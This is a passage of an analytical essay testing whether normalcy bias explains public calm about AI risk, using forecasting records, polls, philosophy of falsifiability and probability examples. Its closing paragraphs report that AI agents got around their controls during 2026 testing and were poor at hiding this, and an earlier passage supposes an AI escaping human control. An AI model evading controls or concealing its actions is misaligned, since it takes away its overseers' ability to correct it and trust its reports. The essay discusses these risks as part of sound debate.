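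Normalcy bias may explain these errors, but Todd gives two other reasons for his own, and someone without the bias could have made either mistake. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When progress is exponential, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

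The Forecasting Research Institute has scored an earlier and more formal set of forecasts, from a tournament it ran from June through October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%.

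The same forecasters expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. A general tendency to expect the future to resemble the present would have led them to predict too little change.

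A habit of expecting continuity would have served forecasters well. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that always predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Todd notes that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to expect continuity, and on GDP and employment that expectation has held up so far.

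Some people who warn about AI have made the opposite mistake and predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote it, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress on those measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. The predictions were still closer than most forecasts, so people who warn about AI have the better record on its speed.

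Underestimating how fast AI will improve is different from underestimating how dangerous it is. Someone could expect superhuman AI next year and think people will keep control of it, or expect it in 40 years and think it will kill everyone. Faster progress adds to the danger because it leaves less time for safety research and new laws. But the danger also depends on what the systems end up trying to do and whether anyone can stop them, and benchmark scores aren't enough to determine either.

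The institute found almost no correlation between the tournament forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. If people who misjudged AI's progress also misjudged its danger, one might expect the more accurate forecasters to give different odds of catastrophe than the less accurate ones. The evidence is weak, because only 38 questions had resolved and many were unrelated to AI, but it doesn't support treating poor forecasts of progress as a sign of misplaced calm.

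### Worry without action

In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters polled) did not list AI among their top two issues. The figures also imply that most of the 6% who did list AI did not think extinction was likely, so they were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

Few people have protested either. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to SmarterArticles, PauseAI called it the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. Pew Research Center found in another survey that about half of US adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024.

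Using a chatbot is weak evidence of what someone believes about AI risk, since giving it up would not make anyone safer from extinction. The low priority voters give AI is better evidence, but it can also be explained without normalcy bias. POLITICO asked whether AI would destroy humanity "someday", and a voter who expects that in a hundred years can reasonably put this year's medical bills first.

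Distrust may also leave worried people with nobody to turn to. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. In Labow's report, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. A voter who trusts neither party has no obvious candidate to support, though the polls don't show that distrust keeps people from acting.

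Many of the same people want others to act. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Supporting a rule in a survey takes no effort, so these answers don't prove strong conviction, but they are evidence that people see some threat.

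Of the explanation's four predictions, the one that people will forecast AI progress too slowly has the best support. But it concerns how fast AI advances, and uncertainty about the trend explains the slow forecasts about as well. The prediction that people will express little concern is mostly wrong for the United States in 2026, unless "little concern" means that they give the issue low priority. Nobody has properly tested the prediction that warnings fail to move people who are calm. People do fail to act, but powerlessness, distrust and a belief that the danger is far off can each explain this even if people don't underestimate the risk. Financial interest may help explain why some insiders are calm, but it can hardly explain the priorities of voters with no stake in an AI company.

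## Whether the charge can be tested, and whether it cuts both ways

An advocate can fit nearly all of these findings to normalcy bias after the fact. The advocate can say that people who report being calm have the bias, that people who report being worried but do nothing don't really believe it, that people who laugh are fending off an unpleasant idea, and that people who argue are rationalising. If every response except agreement counts as evidence of the bias, no response could show that the explanation is wrong.

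The philosopher Karl Popper (1957) made this complaint about Marxism and psychoanalysis. Followers thought these theories were plainly true, so anyone who disagreed had to be refusing to see the truth, either because of class interest or because of repressions that still needed analysis. A Marxist could find confirmation on every page of a newspaper, including in what the paper left out. Popper came to see this endless confirmation as a weakness.

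Some writing about AI comes close to the same pattern. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, classify doubts about AI risk "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which treats the doubts as mistakes from the start. But they also respond to the doubts themselves. One objection is that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and they quote the reply that a better comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. A reader can judge that reply without attributing a bias to anyone.

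### Measuring the bias separately

Researchers could test the explanation by measuring normalcy bias on questions unrelated to AI. They might ask people to estimate the chance of hazards that nobody alive has experienced but that have left a physical record, such as a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact. They would also ask about familiar hazards such as house fires, because some people give low estimates for everything. Someone who underestimates the unfamiliar hazards more than the familiar ones shows the bias.

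If people who underrate supervolcanoes and asteroids also gave lower odds of an AI catastrophe, after allowing for their knowledge, politics and trust in experts, the explanation would gain support; otherwise it would lose some. If most people turned out to overrate supervolcanoes and asteroids, there would be little normalcy bias to explain complacency about AI.

An experiment could go further by varying the supposed cause of complacency while keeping the threat the same. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley did this by letting smoke into a waiting room. Of the people waiting alone, 75% reported it, compared with 10% of those waiting with two people whom the experimenters had told to ignore it. To test normalcy bias, one group could go through a realistic simulation of an AI failure while another group reads the same facts. If people are calm because they lack experience of such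 failures, the simulation should worry them more than the reading does.

Nobody seems to have run either kind of study on AI. Toyama and Nagamine looked for a normality bias about the pandemic, but did not connect it to opinions about AI. Kestin and Soares measured opinions before and after an argument, and found that people who raised their estimates of the risk also tended to become more confident in them. They took this as a sign that beliefs had really changed. Without a separate measure of bias, an advocate could say that the people who changed their minds had overcome the bias and the rest still had it.

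Critics make the same complaint about the advocates. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their own critics tell them their work will destroy the world, but offer no standard argument or single text they could respond to. The complaint has some force against forecasts of catastrophe that give no date and predict no earlier signs that could be checked. It has less force against forecasts such as *AI 2027*, which included numerical predictions that its writers later graded.

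### Why people believe something and whether it is true

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run an AI company, Mechanize, which gives them a financial reason to dismiss the danger. Their argument could still be right, and rejecting it because of where it came from would be the genetic fallacy.

C. S. Lewis coined the name "Bulverism" for a common form of it, in which someone assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains how the opponent came to be so silly. Lewis argued that "you must show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why" (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). His example was a man who believes he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to work through the sum. If the sum is wrong, psychology may then help explain the error.

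PauseAI's use of normalcy bias has this problem because it assumes the danger and then explains why people miss it. But a debunking explanation, which offers the cause of a belief as a reason to distrust it, can be relevant. Many people have no argument about AI and are reassured because others are calm, so it matters whether those others would have noticed a real danger.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 warnings about new technologies are correct, and that people dismiss 30% of the correct warnings and 90% of the mistaken ones. They then dismiss 60 correct warnings and 720 mistaken ones. A warning has a 20% chance of being correct before we know how people responded, and about an 8% chance (60 in 780) if we know only that they dismissed it. Dismissal is good evidence of safety in this example because people usually notice when a danger is real.

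Now suppose normalcy bias makes people dismiss 80% of the correct warnings. They then dismiss 160 correct warnings and the same 720 mistaken ones, so a dismissed warning has a 160 in 880 chance of being correct, or about 18%.

| Share of correct warnings dismissed | Share of mistaken warnings dismissed | Chance that a dismissed warning is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 8% |
| 80% | 90% | 18% |
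| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 90% | 21% |

So the diagnosis can undo most of the reassurance that other people's calm provides. But it can't raise the estimate above the original 20% unless people are more likely to dismiss a correct warning than a mistaken one. This could happen if, for example, the most dangerous AI systems were also the most profitable and their makers spent heavily on reassuring the public. An advocate would need evidence about those companies to show this, because normalcy bias alone gives no reason to expect it.

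The same bias can also make alarm less informative. In the first case, people take 140 correct warnings and 80 mistaken ones seriously, so a warning that worries them has a 64% chance of being correct. With the bias, they take seriously only 40 correct warnings but still 80 mistaken ones, and the chance drops to 33%. An advocate who says the public can't recognise a danger like this one therefore has less reason to cite polls in which the public is worried. This assumes that the bias leaves reactions to mistaken warnings unchanged. If it also prevented most false alarms, public worry would be stronger evidence of danger.

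These calculations also treat dismissal as a bare reaction. Once someone gives a reason for being calm, other people can check the reason.

### Biases that could explain fear of AI

In *Caution On Bias Arguments* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander calls it unproductive, and even toxic, to dismiss a view by saying that people hold it only because of bias. He argues that everyone is biased all the time, so there is always a bias to point to. On a later blog, Astral Codex Ten, he adds that if one person cites a tendency to worry too much, another can cite a tendency to ignore problems that are frightening or expensive to fix. Someone still has to work out which tendency to correct for.

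People have used several biases to explain belief in AI risk. A mathematician who had considered working on AI safety, and then became sceptical, blamed three:

- **Misleading language.** The phrase "self-driving car" suggests a driver with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine following rules that its makers wrote. The mathematician found no argument for AI risk that stayed convincing after this kind of translation.
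- **The wish to matter.** Someone who already has an interesting, respected and well-paid job can still want cosmic significance, and preventing extinction offers it.
- **Anchoring.** People usually write probabilities as percentages with a few digits, so a chance as small as 1 in 10⁵⁰ looks absurd even if it is right.

This is a candid account of how one person came to believe something, but it gives little reason to think the risk is small. The mathematician offered to make the case for a small risk separately. The translation can also mislead, because today's AI systems learn much of their behaviour from data rather than simply following rules a programmer wrote.

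Another critic blamed fear of AI on status quo bias and a dislike of uncertainty, which together lead people to accept a new technology only if it is much better than the old one. When a reader objected, the critic agreed that armchair psychoanalysis wasn't really useful, but thought that a bias known to affect a whole population could still justify adjusting that population's estimates. That seems a fair standard for normalcy bias too. To make the adjustment, one would need to know in which direction people err on comparable questions, and by how much.

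Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* gives a historical explanation. In the early 2000s, groups devoted to highly rational thinking began to study threats to humanity. They reasoned that it could be worth spending a lot of money to prevent even a very unlikely catastrophe if it was bad enough. For years they asked what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence. When ChatGPT appeared, anything suddenly seemed possible, and they began asking what would happen *when* someone did. Newport thinks they had been absorbed in the subject for so long that they took its arrival as proof they had been right, and came to see themselves as potential saviours of humanity.

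Excitement about ChatGPT doesn't easily explain everyone's worry. Yudkowsky, whose interview prompted Newport's essay, had once given a 90% chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, and had disowned that figure long before ChatGPT. An AI safety researcher who replied below the essay agreed with Newport that today's language models won't lead to superintelligence, but thought another method might well do so within 20 years. The researcher pointed out that people routinely plan that far ahead for retirement and infrastructure.

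Newport argued on technical grounds that nobody knows how to build superintelligence. As evidence, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations, but coding models have since gone far past that. The error shows an advantage of technical claims, which events can disprove much more easily than a story about someone's motives. It doesn't settle the larger argument.

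### Worst-case thinking

The closest counterpart to normalcy bias may be worst-case thinking, which the security expert Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He was writing about terrorism and other familiar fears, and made four objections. People who think this way weigh an action's risks but not its benefits. They expect anyone proposing something to prove that disaster is impossible. They can justify opposite policies, because a nuclear power plant might melt down but a country without one might run short of power. And they treat ignorance as a reason to act, because they fill gaps in their knowledge with whatever they can imagine.

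Schneier's criticism applies to an AI-risk advocate who demands proof that AI can never cause a catastrophe, but not to one who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and weighs the downsides of a pause against it, because that person isn't treating extinction as certain. Schneier also says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it, but with AI both sides propose one, since companies want to build a new kind of system and campaigners want governments to stop them.

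In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke defends paying attention to extreme outcomes. Clarke accepts that people need to think in probabilities, but warns against focusing on them so much that they overlook possibilities. People can consider both by studying a worst case to prepare for it, without assuming it will happen.

A signature on a warning can overstate how worried the signer is. Schneier signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI, but then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that the risk was worth taking seriously but not something to panic over, and he regretted having paid more attention to the comparison than to the word "extinction".

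Abnormalcy bias concerns people's ability to cope, so someone who only overestimates the chance of a flood doesn't have it. It is therefore not quite the opposite of normalcy bias that it appears to be.

The distinction is less clear for extinction, because whether people cope helps determine whether it happens. Suppose two people agree that there is a 20% chance of an AI system escaping human control. One thinks there is a 90% chance that people would then fail to stop it, which makes the chance of catastrophe 18%. The other puts the chance of failing to stop it at 30%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 6%. If the second person is right, abnormalcy bias could explain the first person's whole error, because they disagree only about how well people would respond.

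### When it is reasonable to expect continuity

Humans have never gone extinct, so some critics say any estimate of the risk from AI should start from a base rate of zero. *Memetic Judo #1* replies that a species can go extinct only once, so anyone alive to count past human extinctions will get zero. The reply removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't evidence that extinction is more likely. Scientists can avoid this problem when they estimate the risk from asteroids, because they can count craters, but they have no similar record for AI.

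Failed predictions of doom are better evidence, because people survive to count them. But what they show depends on what else is counted. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists fears that came to little, such as overpopulation and global cooling, alongside dangers that people took too lightly, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To use past false alarms as a guide, someone would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side argues in a similar way when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen.

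AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* cites two camps that the economist Tyler Cowen described on 3 March 2020, early in the Covid outbreak. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" trusted their own experience over mathematical arguments and doubted that the worst would happen. The base-raters' outlook closely resembles normalcy bias, but Cowen noted that research on forecasting often favours it, because most of the world doesn't change quickly most of the time. The growthers were right about Covid, but a single case can't show which camp is right more often.

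Narayanan and Kapoor expect continuity because of how technologies spread, not because of a low base rate of catastrophe. They think no useful comparison class exists for AI risk. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes three separate stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and adoption. Each stage takes time, and they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

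They give several reasons for the delay. One is safety. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Another is unusual situations, which Prospect cites as a reason self-driving cars have taken longer than expected. Organisations also have to change. Narayanan compares AI to the electrification of factories, which had to reorganise their work before they got the full benefit. Many people can also adopt a tool without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

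The AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions won't determine the pace. Doctors began using ChatGPT on their own while hospitals were still struggling with specialised tools. More importantly, AI companies can use their latest models to improve the next ones without waiting for hospitals or factories to adapt. If that produces a sudden jump in what AI can do, the slow spread of earlier technologies is a poor guide.

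*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) stresses that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It argues that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, which gives society many chances to intervene. In 2026, AI agents at leading companies got around their controls during testing, before wide deployment. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI would improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

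Kapoor and Narayanan still think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the behaviour became public and provoked a fierce reaction while it was far from causing serious harm. People whose calm came only from normalcy bias would have had no such argument to revise. But the argument depends on future failures also becoming visible while they are small. Kapoor and Narayanan note that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and more capable agents might be better at it.
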